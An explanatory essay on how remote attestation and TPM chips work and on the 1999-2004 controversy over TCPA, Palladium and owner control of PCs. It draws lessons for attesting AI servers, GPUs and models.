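# Lessons from the trusted computing controversy for attesting AI models and compute

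## How a computer proves what software it is running

In remote attestation, a machine sends a distant party signed evidence of the software it has loaded. A bank could use it to refuse transactions with a compromised computer, and a company could use it to keep infected laptops off its network. The computer industry designed it for personal computers around 2000, in the security chip of an alliance called TCPA and in a Microsoft project called Palladium. Critics soon attacked it as a way to take control of computers from their owners. Cloud companies now use remote attestation to show which AI software a server runs, and researchers have proposed it for checking how AI chips are used.

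Proving what software a computer is running is difficult because a program can always give a false account of itself. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) traces the design to the malware of the late 1990s. Malicious code that ran with the same privileges as the antivirus program could simply switch that program off. Some malware had also moved into the firmware and the bootloader, which run before the operating system and which antivirus programs rarely checked. The designers therefore wanted to keep a record of the machine's software where that software could not rewrite it. They put the record in a separate chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which was meant to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind the chip, maintains its specification, the *TPM 2.0 Library*, whose current version dates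 from March 2026.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody should be able to find two files that share a hash, so 32 bytes can stand in for a file of many gigabytes. When hardware records the hash of a piece of software, a configuration or some data, engineers call that hash a measurement.

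Attestation assumes that attackers cannot compute two different files with the same hash, and this assumption can fail. The early TPMs used a hash function called SHA-1, whose designers intended the search for two such files to take at least 2^80 attempts. An attack published in 2005 cut this to 2^69, and in 2013 Osborn and Challener gave an estimate of about 2^61.5. TPM 2.0 therefore lets manufacturers replace the hash function without redesigning everything around it.

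A hash only distinguishes one program from another, "without conveying any sort of value judgment", as Seth Schoen wrote in *Trusted Computing* in 2003 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. To know whose key it is, they also need a certificate, which is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain device or company.

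### Measured boot and the chained register

A computer starts in stages. Code in read-only memory loads the firmware, the firmware loads the bootloader, and the bootloader loads the core of the operating system, which starts applications. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before handing over control.

The TPM keeps these hashes in special registers that no software can set directly. Software can only ask the chip to extend a register, by the rule

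new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means writing two strings one after the other. According to Microsoft's *PCR banks on TPM 2.0 devices*, a PC's TPM has at least 24 such registers, and the first 16 return to their starting value only when the TPM itself resets. A malicious program that loads late in the sequence therefore cannot erase the measurement that the previous stage took of it. It can add more values on top. To bring the register back to an innocent value it would have to find an input that hashes to exactly that value, which is the search the hash function is supposed to make hopeless.

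As an example of the chain, suppose a machine loads firmware, an operating system and an application, in that order. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy function with two-digit results, which squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The hashes of the three components are 41, 17 and 68, and the register starts at 00.

Writing 00 and 41 together gives 0041. Its square is 1681, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 97, so the register now holds 32. Appending the operating system's number, 17, gives 3217, and squaring that and dividing by 97 leaves 62. Appending the application's number, 68, gives 6268, and the same calculation leaves 11. The register ends at 11 every time a machine with the approved software starts.

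| Register after loading | Approved software | Operating system altered (hash 50) | Application altered (hash 05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| firmware | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| operating system | 62 | 73 | 62 |
| application | 11 | 16 | 09 |

In the third column, only the operating system has changed. The application is still the approved one, but its step starts from 73 instead of 62, so the final value differs. Loading the approved application before the approved operating system would also change the final value, to 01.

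A verifier, the party that checks the evidence, expects 11. If it receives 16 it knows that the machine did not load the approved software in the approved order, and from that number alone it can tell nothing more. (An attacker could force the toy register back to 11 in a few dozen guesses. SHA-256, the function that newer TPMs support, has 2^256 possible values.)

To show which component changed, the machine also keeps a log of each component and its hash. Malware could edit the log, which sits in ordinary storage, but the verifier can detect edits by recomputing the chain from the log and comparing the result with the register. If they match, the verifier can see that the operating system changed, but not what the change does. A security patch and a back door both produce an unfamiliar hash, so the verifier can accept the new version only after somebody it relies on has examined that version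 and published its hash.

The whole chain also depends on the first code that runs. A TPM never inspects software and only records the hashes the firmware sends it. If the first code is malicious, it can send the hash of clean firmware while loading something else. Osborn and Challener therefore want that code to be completely write-protected. It is part of the root of trust, the hardware and manufacturer keys on which every later check depends. In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of how attestation systems fit together, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues use "root of trust" for components that somebody has to vouch for because the machine produces no evidence about them.

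### From the register to a signed report

To get the measurements out of the machine in a form it can trust, the verifier first sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The TPM hashes its register values together with the nonce and signs the result with a private key reserved for this purpose. The signed result is called an attestation report, or quote.

Without the nonce, an operator could save a report from when the machine was clean and resend it whenever someone asked. A correct nonce in the report shows that the chip signed after the verifier chose the number. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the nonce does not show when the measurements were taken, since a server that started in March can sign its March measurements in June. Anything that happened in between is missing from the report unless a program measured it. Microsoft's *Control the health of Windows devices*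 acknowledges a related gap in lists of approved software, which cannot stop an attacker from feeding malicious content to an approved program that has a flaw.

The verifier must next establish that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip and not to a program imitating one. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how this works on an Nvidia H100, one of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture. The GPU derives a second key, which signs the reports, from a secret fused into the chip and the measurements of its firmware. Five certificates link this report key to the device's own key and then to Nvidia's self-signed root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate instead of the one the machine supplies, since a compromised driver could have supplied a false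 one. It also asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

The verifier only then checks the 64 measurements in the H100's report. It downloads signed files from Nvidia containing the reference values, which are the measurements expected for that version of the driver and firmware, and compares the two sets. If even one measurement doesn't match, the verifier treats the GPU as not being in the expected state.

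*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reduces the verifier's work to checking the signature chain, the reference values and the freshness of the nonce. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such checks detect tampering. Jin and colleagues ran a safety filter for an AI agent inside an attested environment on Amazon's cloud, and had the program put a hash of each question and answer into the report. Changing a line of the filter's code produced a measurement that did not match the expected value in all 10 trials. Changing one byte of the report broke the signature in all 100 trials, and changing the agent's answer broke the match with the hash in all 100. The trials covered only these simple changes to code and messages, not attacks on the hardware, and they assumed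 that Amazon was honest.

### Reporting, blocking and locking

People often confuse measured boot with secure boot. In secure boot, the firmware checks the signature on each piece of boot software and refuses to run anything without an acceptable one. Microsoft's *Secure Boot* describes the aim as starting the PC only with software that its manufacturer trusts. Measured boot records whatever loads, good or bad, and in Microsoft's Windows version a failed measurement "won't stop the boot process". A company's server can later check the report and deny the laptop access to the company's files.

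Under secure boot, the machine runs only software signed with a key on a list that the manufacturer installed. Under measured boot, the owner can run any software, and each outside party decides whether to deal with a machine running it. A signature check passes every version signed with an accepted key until someone revokes that version, whereas a measurement identifies one exact version.

A TPM can also use measurements to control access to data. In sealed storage, it encrypts a key and will decrypt it only while its registers hold chosen values. Microsoft's BitLocker protects its disk encryption key this way, so a changed bootloader cannot decrypt the disk. Schoen used the example of a private diary. A worm of that period called SirCam e-mailed files from people's computers to strangers. A sealed diary would be unreadable on a stranger's machine, and on the owner's machine only the program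 that sealed it could read it.

A key locked to a TPM's register values becomes unavailable when those values change, whatever the reason. Microsoft warns that switching a TPM from SHA-1 to SHA-256 changes all the register values, so BitLocker can no longer obtain its key even though the software on the machine has not changed. The user then needs a recovery key.

Sealing also works remotely, with a server that holds the key and releases it only to a machine whose report passes. Birkholz and colleagues give a machine learning example in which a manufacturer ships devices that contain an encrypted model and sends the decryption key only after attestation. The manufacturer may want to hide the model even from the customers who bought the devices.

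### Confidential virtual machines and their GPUs

A TPM report describes the machine's software from the firmware up. If the operating system has a security flaw, even a correct measurement of the application running on it provides little assurance. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the report to be true. On an ordinary PC, it includes the entire operating system. On a rented cloud server, it also includes the cloud company's hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and can normally read the memory of each.

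A trusted execution environment (TEE) takes much of this out of the trusted computing base by isolating a region of the processor from the rest of the machine, including the machine's operating system. Intel's first widely known version, SGX, protected a single application. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that it had little memory and needed specially written software. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX instead protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The processor encrypts the memory of this "confidential virtual machine" with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and existing programs run in it more or less unchanged. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the hardware as keeping the memory secret, detecting tampering with it, and providing a signed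 measurement of the software loaded at launch.

This protection has limits. The operator can still switch the machine off and see which parts of memory the program uses, even though the contents are encrypted. The hardware also doesn't restrict what the program does with its data. If the software inside sends everything to another server, Gloria Z observes, confidentiality is lost even though the encryption is unbroken. The trusted computing base still includes the guest operating system and the processor maker's own firmware. Researchers have also defeated several of these processors' protections outright.

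AI work mostly happens on GPUs, which have their own memory outside the processor's encryption. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends this protection to GPUs, but it works only alongside a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. The GPU cannot read that machine's private memory, so the two exchange encrypted data through unprotected memory, using keys established at startup. Asad and Grunseid tested this mode on eight Nvidia B200s and found that well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3% of their throughput when answering queries and 10 to 13% in training, while badly configured ones lost 30 to 40%.

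The two chips produce separate reports, and the verifier must confirm that both describe one system. Otherwise an operator could attach a genuine report from a GPU in another rack. Birkholz and colleagues treat such a machine as a composite device, in which a lead component gathers the evidence of the others and passes it on. In AI servers, the main processor has this role. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential machines, anchors trust in the processor and puts the GPU's evidence into a combined report for each machine. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), software in the virtual machine obtains the GPU's signed report, then places it in the Intel report's field for user data, so that Intel's signature covers both. A key server checks the combined evidence, and each virtual machine's disk stays encrypted until its measurements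 have matched the expected values.

Intel's signature shows that the virtual machine supplied the nested GPU report, but the software inside the virtual machine is responsible for requesting that report from the right GPU. The verifier can trust the pairing only because it has also checked the measurement of that software.

It is unclear how much of the GPU's part anyone outside Nvidia can check. Gu and colleagues found that the functions of the GPU's security processors are largely undocumented and that most of the code is closed, even though all of that closed code is part of the trusted computing base. They had to piece the design together from patents, a conference talk, a forum post and the traffic between driver and chip.

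### The four parties

Attestation connects a chip maker, an owner, a software author and a verifier, and each has to take something on trust.

The chip maker relies on its own factories to install the secret key, and it signs the certificate that authenticates the key. Birkholz and colleagues observe that when a manufacturer generates keys outside the device and copies them in, the keys exist unencrypted somewhere and may be protected only by locked doors and limited access. Anyone who copied such a key could forge reports that pass every check.

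The owner is whoever possesses the machine, which in a data centre is usually the operator. In many designs the owner must not be able to extract or alter the signing key, because otherwise the owner could sign false reports. So the owner runs a component that it cannot fully inspect, and trusts the chip maker to ensure that the component does only what the documentation describes. The owner also has to trust the verifier with the contents of the report, which can reveal, for example, that the machine runs firmware with a known weakness.

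The software author publishes the program or its reference values. The author needs little from the other parties unless the program contains a trade secret. In that case, the chip maker's isolation must protect the secret from the machine's owner, who has the machine on site and unlimited time to attack it.

The verifier trusts the chip maker's root key, the source of the reference values and whoever examined the software behind them. It must also decide whether to trust the computer's owner, since someone with physical possession can attempt further attacks. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may reasonably trust a device in its own building but distrust an identical one in somebody else's. The verifier cannot use this procedure to check the chip maker, on whom all the other parties depend.

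One organisation can have several of these roles. In Bicakci's example, a public agency uses an AI model to help score grant applications, and an appeals board wants to confirm that the agency used the model it declared. The agency may own the server and have built the scoring software, or it may rent both from a provider. The board is the verifier in either case, and a valid report does not show whether the scores were fair.

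For a system like the agency's, "the software" has two parts. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model turns input into output. The runtime is the software that loads the weights and runs the model, together with its settings, filters and tools. A measurement taken at launch may cover only the runtime, because the runtime often loads the weights afterwards. In that case, the report identifies the model only if the measured software hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the evidence.

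## The first designs and whom they were meant to stop, 1999 to 2004

Before anyone sold a chip that could report on a computer's software, researchers had worked out how a computer could check that software for its own benefit. Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, described AEGIS, a modified IBM PC that verified each piece of code before running it, and they presented the work at a security conference in 1997. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (2003), in his hostile guide *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, thought the idea of a trusted boot process for modern machines had first appeared in this paper. Arbaugh and colleagues credited an earlier proposal by Bennet Yee, in which a secure coprocessor took control of the machine before anything else ran. Most computers would have needed a redesign to do that, while AEGIS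 needed only a cheap memory card and changes to the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC.

AEGIS divided the start of the computer into levels, from a small block of trusted code at level 0 to the operating system at level 4. Each level hashed the next one and compared the result with a signed value. In the ideal case, before the PC's expansion cards complicate the chain, the rule is

integrity(0) = true

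integrity(i + 1) = integrity(i) AND check(level i + 1)

so a level counts as intact only if its own check succeeded and every level below it is intact. Nothing verifies level 0, whose integrity the rule simply assumes.

Arbaugh and colleagues considered three responses to a failed check. If the computer only warned the user, it might still run malicious code. If it refused to start, an attacker could disable a network switch by corrupting a single file. AEGIS therefore fetched a clean copy of the component from its memory card or a trusted server, then restarted. Arbaugh and colleagues estimated that all the checks would add about 0.17 seconds to the startup time of a 90 MHz Pentium.

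A new operating system would also fail the check, so whoever controlled the signatures decided what the machine could run. AEGIS offered no protection against someone who swapped the hardware, since Arbaugh and colleagues assumed that an adversary would be "unable or unwilling" to replace the motherboard or BIOS. It also produced no evidence for an outsider to check.

### Intel's serial number

Intel wanted remote parties to be able to recognise a machine. In January 1999, it announced that every Pentium III processor would contain a unique serial number. Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel* summarised the company's plan to start with "establishing identity for the platform" that year and add further security features in 2000.

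The British security consultant Brian Gladman (1999), in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, explained that one processor instruction read the serial number and another blocked all reading until the next restart. Intel recommended a Windows utility that would block reading by default, but it also recommended that the BIOS leave the number readable. Any installed program could therefore read the number by running before the utility, whatever the owner had chosen. Gladman objected that Intel had weighed the risks and benefits for PC owners instead of letting them decide, though he did not object to serial numbers in principle.

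The number was also poor evidence of identity. A website that asked for it received whatever the software on the PC sent back, and a patched operating system could send a made-up number. Bruce Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, compared this to a merchant who is allowed to ask customers for their identity card number but not to look at the card. Unlike a TPM's reports, the Pentium III's number was not signed.

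Privacy groups called for a boycott and turned the "Intel Inside" logo into "Big Brother Inside". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three other organisations warned in a letter, reproduced in the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), that the number could turn a largely anonymous web into one where people had to identify themselves to take part. By March, IBM, Dell, Gateway and Compaq had said they would disable it in the BIOS, according to *Computer Makers Join Forces on Privacy Problem* (1999).

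Intel left the number out of its next processor. *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (McCullagh, 2000) quotes an anonymous source at the company who said the security gains were "not sufficient to overcome the bad rep". A spokesman quoted in The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000) denied that privacy groups had forced the change. He said better technologies were emerging, such as those promoted by an industry alliance that Intel had helped found.

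Anderson connects the two projects more closely. In his account, Intel had planned since the mid-1990s to build the functions of a security chip into its processors by 2000, and the serial number was a first step. After the protests, he says, Intel formed a consortium so that it would not face opposition alone. The plan that Tom's Hardware summarised supports this sequence, with identity first and other security features second, but the motive for forming a consortium is Anderson's inference.

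### The alliance and its chip

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft announced the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) on 11 October 1999. In *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join*, a press release that Metzger (1999) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list, they promised a common hardware standard for storing secrets, generating random numbers and supplying "platform integrity information". They also promised that a computer's owner would keep "complete control over information contained by the system". The release included endorsements from David Farber, a designer of AEGIS, and from Gladman, who had criticised the serial number eight months earlier.

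The alliance published version 1.0 of its specification in January 2001. IBM's Jim Ward said in Redmond Channel Partner's *IBM Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (2001) that he expected the first buyers to be large companies that wanted to keep data from leaving the organisation. The official description of version 1.1b of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCPA Main Specification* (2002) states that the chip alone does not make a computer secure.

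The best contemporary account of what the chip did is David Safford's *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA/Palladium/DRM* (2002). Safford, an IBM researcher who had one in his own machine, wrote in his own name to answer the chip's critics. He described three groups of functions. The first generated and used cryptographic keys, much as a smartcard does. The second stored boot measurements and sealed data to them. The third let the owner reset the chip, take ownership of it and switch functions on or off.

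The chip was passive. It received requests and returned answers, and unlike AEGIS it had no means of stopping altered code from running.

IBM was still the only company selling products that supported the specification when the Trusted Computing Group replaced the alliance in April 2003. Dennis Fisher (2003) reported in *Trusted Computing Group Forms* that the new group took over the existing specifications and planned others for phones and servers. According to Tech Monitor, the new group could make decisions by a two-thirds majority, whereas the alliance had needed a unanimous steering committee. The new rules also required members to license their relevant patents on reasonable terms, not just disclose them as before. The group's next specification, TPM 1.2, was due later that year.

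### Palladium's second world

Microsoft made Palladium public in June 2002 and renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base, or NGSCB, in January 2003. It was separate from the TCPA chip and a much larger project, though critics often treated the two as one scheme.

A TCPA chip can withhold a key from an altered operating system, but it can't protect the key after releasing it to an approved one. Malware that breaks into Windows after startup can read the key from memory. Palladium was meant to protect data while a program was using it, which required changes throughout the PC.

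According to Safford, Palladium had its own security chip, similar to the TCPA's. It also added a processor privilege level beneath the operating system, a region of memory fenced off by the chipset, and protected paths from the keyboard and to the display. Without those paths, a spy program in Windows could record a password as the user typed it or draw a false window over the real one. Microsoft planned to run a small security kernel, the Nexus, in the protected region of memory alongside ordinary Windows. Anderson also describes a security component inside each protected application, and a set of online servers that hardware and software companies would maintain.

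This arrangement would have made attestation far more informative, because a report could focus on the Nexus and one application instead of covering all of Windows. When Microsoft demonstrated the system in 2003, a remote-control program failed to capture an instant-messaging conversation in the protected environment. Microsoft had to emulate the hardware in software because so little of it existed.

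Palladium's purpose also changed as it developed. Anderson quotes Bill Gates as saying "We came at this thinking about music", and that the company then realised e-mail and documents were more interesting. The same isolated memory could serve two different tasks, protecting an owner's e-mail from a virus and protecting a record company's music from the owner.

In October 2002, Safford could not tell whether Palladium would use the TCPA chip. By April 2003, Microsoft was telling reporters it hoped to support TPM 1.2. Neither Microsoft nor Ward would tell Tech Monitor why the existing version was unsuitable. Microsoft eventually shipped only parts of Palladium.

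### Outside attackers and owners

Safford said the TCPA's designers meant the chip to protect the user's private keys and encrypted files from outside attack through software. The chip generated private keys internally and never released them unencrypted, so a virus with full control of Windows could not copy them, though it might still get the chip to sign something while it was in control. Sealing protected the encrypted files from a virus that altered the operating system.

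The chips were not meant to resist their owners. Safford said nobody had designed them to withstand local hardware attacks, such as analysis of their power consumption, radio emissions or timing. The formal security evaluation target excluded physical tampering. IBM's version sat on a small plug-in board that the owner could pull out, and removing it also cleared the chip's keys.

Keeping a secret from the machine's owner is harder than keeping it from a remote attacker, who can only send the chip commands and read its answers. The owner can also measure the chip's power use during a calculation, watch the wires that connect it to the processor, or replace the firmware that supplies the first measurement. Safford pointed out that watching the wires would not reveal a private key. But an unsealed disk key has to leave the chip before the processor can use it, and later attackers exploited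 this.

An owner has no reason to attack a chip that guards her own keys, and a thief must first steal the computer. But if the chip guards somebody else's secret, every buyer is a possible attacker with as much time as he likes. One success may be enough, because a person who extracts a song from a single PC can give copies to anyone.

Copy protection therefore needs much stronger hardware than the TCPA's designers aimed for. Safford used this as evidence that they had not intended the chip for copy protection. His inference from the hardware is reasonable, but it doesn't establish what later versions would be used for. Online games that try to exclude cheats have the same difficulty. So does a research project that sends calculations to volunteers' computers and wants proof that they ran the program unaltered, since a volunteer who extracted the chip's signing key could forge that proof.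 Someone who rents a server also relies on hardware in another party's possession, and most proposals for attesting AI systems involve the same arrangement.

An employer checking its own laptops for malware fits the original design much better. The employer wants to know whether an outsider has changed the software, and the employee usually does too.

A verifier who has no other relationship with the machine also needs proof that the chip producing the reports is genuine. IBM's chips, the only TCPA products on the market, could protect keys and seal files but could not yet provide that proof. The manufacturer would have had to record each chip's public key, and Safford wrote that IBM had never done so because no customer had asked.

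### Proving that a chip is genuine without naming it

The proof starts from the endorsement key, a key pair unique to each TPM. If a chip signed every report with this key, any two verifiers could compare records and tell whether they had dealt with the same machine. The key would have identified the machine as the Pentium III serial number did, except that nobody could have faked it.

If every chip had the same key, verifiers could not tell individual machines apart. But Jan Camenisch observes in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (2007) that if anyone extracted and published that key, verifiers could not distinguish genuine chips from imitations. The designers needed chips that looked alike to verifiers but that a verifier could still exclude one at a time.

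The TCPA's answer was a privacy certificate authority, an intermediary that keeps a list of all valid chips' endorsement keys. The TPM creates a new signing key and proves to the authority that the key belongs to a listed chip. The authority certifies the key, and the verifier sees only the certificate. If somebody extracts and publishes an endorsement key, the authority removes it from the list. It can also treat a chip as suspect if the chip requests an implausible number of certificates.

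Safford stressed that users could choose their authority, use a different one for each identity, or turn off the endorsement key. Camenisch saw two drawbacks. The authority had to be constantly available for transactions, yet as secure as one that normally works offline. And if it shared its records with a verifier, willingly or not, the verifier could identify the chip. Privacy groups complained that hardly anyone had set up such authorities, according to *History of the TPM*, a chapter in a handbook on the chip.

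In 2004, Ernie Brickell, Camenisch and Liqun Chen published a replacement, Direct Anonymous Attestation, which the Trusted Computing Group adopted for TPM 1.2. The chip generates a secret number and obtains a credential for it from an issuer, which never sees the number. The chip can then prove to any verifier that it holds a valid credential, without showing the credential or involving the issuer again.

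| Who | What they learn with a privacy certificate authority | What they learn with Direct Anonymous Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| The authority or issuer | Which chip it is, every time the chip needs a certificate for a new key | Which chip it is, when it issues the credential |
| The verifier | That the signing key belongs to a genuine chip | That a genuine chip signed and, in some settings, whether the same chip has visited before |
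| Both, if they compare records | Which chip it was | Nothing more, if the scheme works as intended |

Smyth, Ryan and Chen, in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, found and repaired a privacy flaw in the original scheme that an eavesdropper could exploit. Even a sound scheme protects only users whose computers are free of malware, because malware can attach an identifying label to every message the chip sends.

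To make exclusion possible, the chip must also send each verifier a tag. It computes the tag by raising a base number to the power of its secret and taking the remainder after division by a large prime. At the same time, it proves that it used the certified secret. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can feasibly recover the secret from the tag.

As a toy example, suppose the prime is 23 and the chip's secret is 6. A bank uses the base 5 and a shop uses the base 7. The bank receives the tag 8, the remainder when 5^6 is divided by 23, and the shop receives 4, the remainder when 7^6 is divided by 23. The bank can recognise the chip when it returns, but the bank and the shop cannot tell from their tags that they have the same customer. If somebody breaks the chip open and publishes the secret, both can calculate the tags it produces and reject them without affecting other chips.

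This works only for secrets that verifiers know about. If an attacker extracts one and tells nobody, it won't be on any list. A verifier might still notice one tag appearing too often, for example because the attacker sold copies of the key, but only if the base stays the same between visits. Picking a random base each time gives the chip's user the most privacy, but it prevents the verifier from noticing such repetition. Camenisch left each verifier to choose based on the risk it would accept.

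## The dispute over who controls the computer, 2002 to 2004

Direct Anonymous Attestation could keep a bank from learning which computer it was dealing with. The bank would still learn what software the computer ran, and it could turn a customer away for running a program the bank didn't approve of. Much of the argument over TCPA and Palladium after the summer of 2002 was about this power over other people's choice of software.

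### Rules that the owner cannot remove

Anderson claimed in his FAQ that trusted computing would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software running on it. He expected each protected application to take its rules from a server that the software company controlled. Because the application would also seal its files, an owner who altered the application to remove a rule could no longer open them. Anderson conceded that Microsoft could already add such restrictions to its media player with an ordinary update. But owners could still alter the player or use a different one, and he thought trusted computing would make both much harder.

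Anderson's worst case was remote censorship. A media player could detect a copied song by its watermark, report it, and delete it on instructions from outside, along with everything else that had come through the same hacked PC. A blacklist could include documents as easily as songs. Anderson predicted that some police force would start with an order against a pornographic picture of a child or a manual on sabotaging railway signals, and that litigants in libel and copyright cases would then seek orders too. Eventually a dictator's secret police could delete everything a dissident had written, including her tax return.

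Anderson also warned of a single point of control, which he compared to making everyone use the same bank, accountant or lawyer. This warning applied to some versions of the plan more than others. In *Cryptography and Competition Policy*, he noted that the first TCPA specification seemed to imply a hierarchy of authorities that would certify hardware and software for the whole industry. After announcing Palladium, Microsoft said that Palladium would have no such hierarchy and that each seller of applications or content would decide which systems to accept. Anderson thought this could be worse for small competitors. If a central authority refused to certify a version of Linux, its maker could sue. Without a central authority, the maker might need approval from many content companies in different countries.

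In his October 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the plan "treacherous computing" because the computer would hold keys that its owner could not see and would use them to enforce other people's rules. He compared it with GPG, an encryption program from his GNU Project. Someone who decrypts a message with GPG gets ordinary text that she can copy or forward, but a program built on trusted computing could show her the message without letting her do either. If her boss used such a program to e-mail her an order to shred audit documents, she could not pass a readable copy to a reporter.

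Stallman agreed with much of what supporters said about the technology's benefits, but he considered those benefits minor. He also did not think people could protect themselves by studying a program's terms before accepting them, since the company could change the terms once they depended on the program. His argument assumes that whoever holds a copy of something should be free to use it. But a patient who sends her medical records to a hospital might want the hospital's use of them restricted in the way he opposed.

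### A law firm with a thousand clients

Anderson thought Microsoft would gain most from making it harder for customers to leave. His example was a law firm that wants to replace Microsoft Office with OpenOffice, a free rival. In 2003, such a firm had to install the new software, train its staff and convert its files. Five years later, in his scenario, the firm would have received protected documents from perhaps a thousand clients. It would then need each client's permission, in the form of a signed digital certificate, to move that client's documents to the new program.

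The firm could not abandon the old files either, because it might need them for six years to defend itself against malpractice claims. By then, some clients would have fallen out with it. If each of the thousand clients independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, ten would refuse on average, and the chance that all of them would agree is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The firm would almost certainly have to keep the old system running alongside the new one.

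Anderson connected this to the value of software companies. He argued that in a market where switching to a competitor is costly, the value of a company's customer base equals the total cost to those customers of switching. By value he meant all the future payments the company can expect, discounted to the present.

Suppose leaving Office would cost a firm £50,000. If Microsoft expected £60,000 in future profit from that firm, a competitor with similar expenses could pay the firm's £50,000 switching costs and still come out £10,000 ahead. If Microsoft expected only £40,000, it could raise its prices by almost £10,000 in total before the firm had a reason to leave. Competition and pricing therefore push the expected profit towards £50,000. Anderson concluded that if trusted computing made switching twice as hard, the value of Microsoft's software business should double.

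He acknowledged that the theory has "some ifs and buts". It assumes, for instance, that a competitor could serve the customer as cheaply. It also shows only that Microsoft had a motive to lock customers in, not that it planned to. Customers could also resist. Anderson thought a law firm would take a serious risk by accepting documents that only certain named partners could open, since those partners might leave or die.

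In *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), an anonymous defender of trusted computing saw lock-in as a drawback that buyers can take into account, as a traveller does when she knows she will have to eat at the local restaurants. The comparison works for a buyer who chooses the restriction herself, but in Anderson's example the clients choose the restrictions and the law firm bears the burden when it wants to switch.

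### Safford's rebuttal

Safford published his reply a year before the defence that compared lock-in to a holiday. He answered three critics: Anderson; Lucky Green, who had attacked the project in a conference talk; and William Arbaugh, one of the designers of AEGIS. He accused them of treating TCPA, Palladium and copy protection as a single scheme, presenting speculation as fact, and misunderstanding the specification. He defended only TCPA. His personal opinion was that copy protection was "stupid" because it could never work and took away rights consumers already had.

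Safford was right about how the chip worked. The first version of Anderson's FAQ said that the chip took control when the PC started and checked each component before running it. Safford pointed out that it could do neither. In the revised FAQ of August 2003, Anderson described the chip as "passive", but he presented this as a change in the design rather than a correction.

Anderson's first version also claimed that the chip would keep checking for pirated operating systems even after the owner had turned the chip off. Safford replied that this required a list of banned serial numbers and that no such list existed, and Anderson dropped the claim. He still said that components would be checked against lists of approved and revoked components, but by Palladium's security kernel rather than the chip.

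The complaint about speculation was also justified for the censorship scenario, at least as a description of TCPA. A program would delete a dissident's files only if its developer had built in that function and somebody ordered its use, and neither decision involved the chip. But Anderson was also predicting what companies and courts would do with programs that owners could not alter, and the absence of such programs in 2002 did not refute that prediction.

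The outcome on free software was mixed. Anderson had said that a company would need to pay for an expensive evaluation before its version of Linux could get a certificate from the TCPA. Safford answered that the TCPA did not certify code and that IBM was preparing to release its TCPA software for Linux under a free licence. IBM released it, as Schoen confirmed in his 2003 report. Anderson nevertheless repeated his claim about certification in his revision. But part of his concern did not depend on TCPA certification. If servers accept only programs whose hashes they recognise, people may be free to change a program's source code and still be unable to use the result.

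Safford was right in October 2002 that TCPA and Palladium were separate projects, but the distinction mattered less as Microsoft moved towards using the Trusted Computing Group's next chip. A year later, Schoen found the two designs similar enough to criticise as one architecture. Both included remote attestation and, with the right operating system, could use it in the same way.

Safford answered the charge that TCPA would serve copy protection by comparing the chip to encryption. Governments had tried to ban encryption because terrorists could use it, he wrote, and people had realised that it could serve good or bad purposes. He thought trusted computing was a neutral tool in the same way. This fairly answers critics who condemned the whole chip because of one possible use, but it does not address Schoen's narrower objection.

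### Browsers, Samba and the right to be vague

Schoen accepted most of Palladium. He wanted its isolated memory, protected paths for keyboard and screen, and sealed storage, and thought each could stop real attacks. He also rejected several popular criticisms, writing that neither TCPA nor Palladium inherently prevented a PC from running any particular program or required a mechanism for spying on users.

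Schoen objected to remote attestation because it would always report accurately what software a computer was running, even when this harmed the computer's owner. He considered it a valuable feature of the PC that outsiders could not reliably tell what software someone was running, and so could not penalise her for running it.

Web browsers were his simplest example. A browser identifies itself to each website, but users can change the identification it sends. Some banks claimed to require Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and customers with other browsers got in by having them identify themselves as Internet Explorer. Users of competing browsers did the same when Microsoft's own MSN site briefly blocked them. If the site had required attestation, the hash of the competing browser would have revealed the false identification. A site's owner could also require attestation for reasons unrelated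 to security, such as making visitors use a program that forced them to view advertisements.

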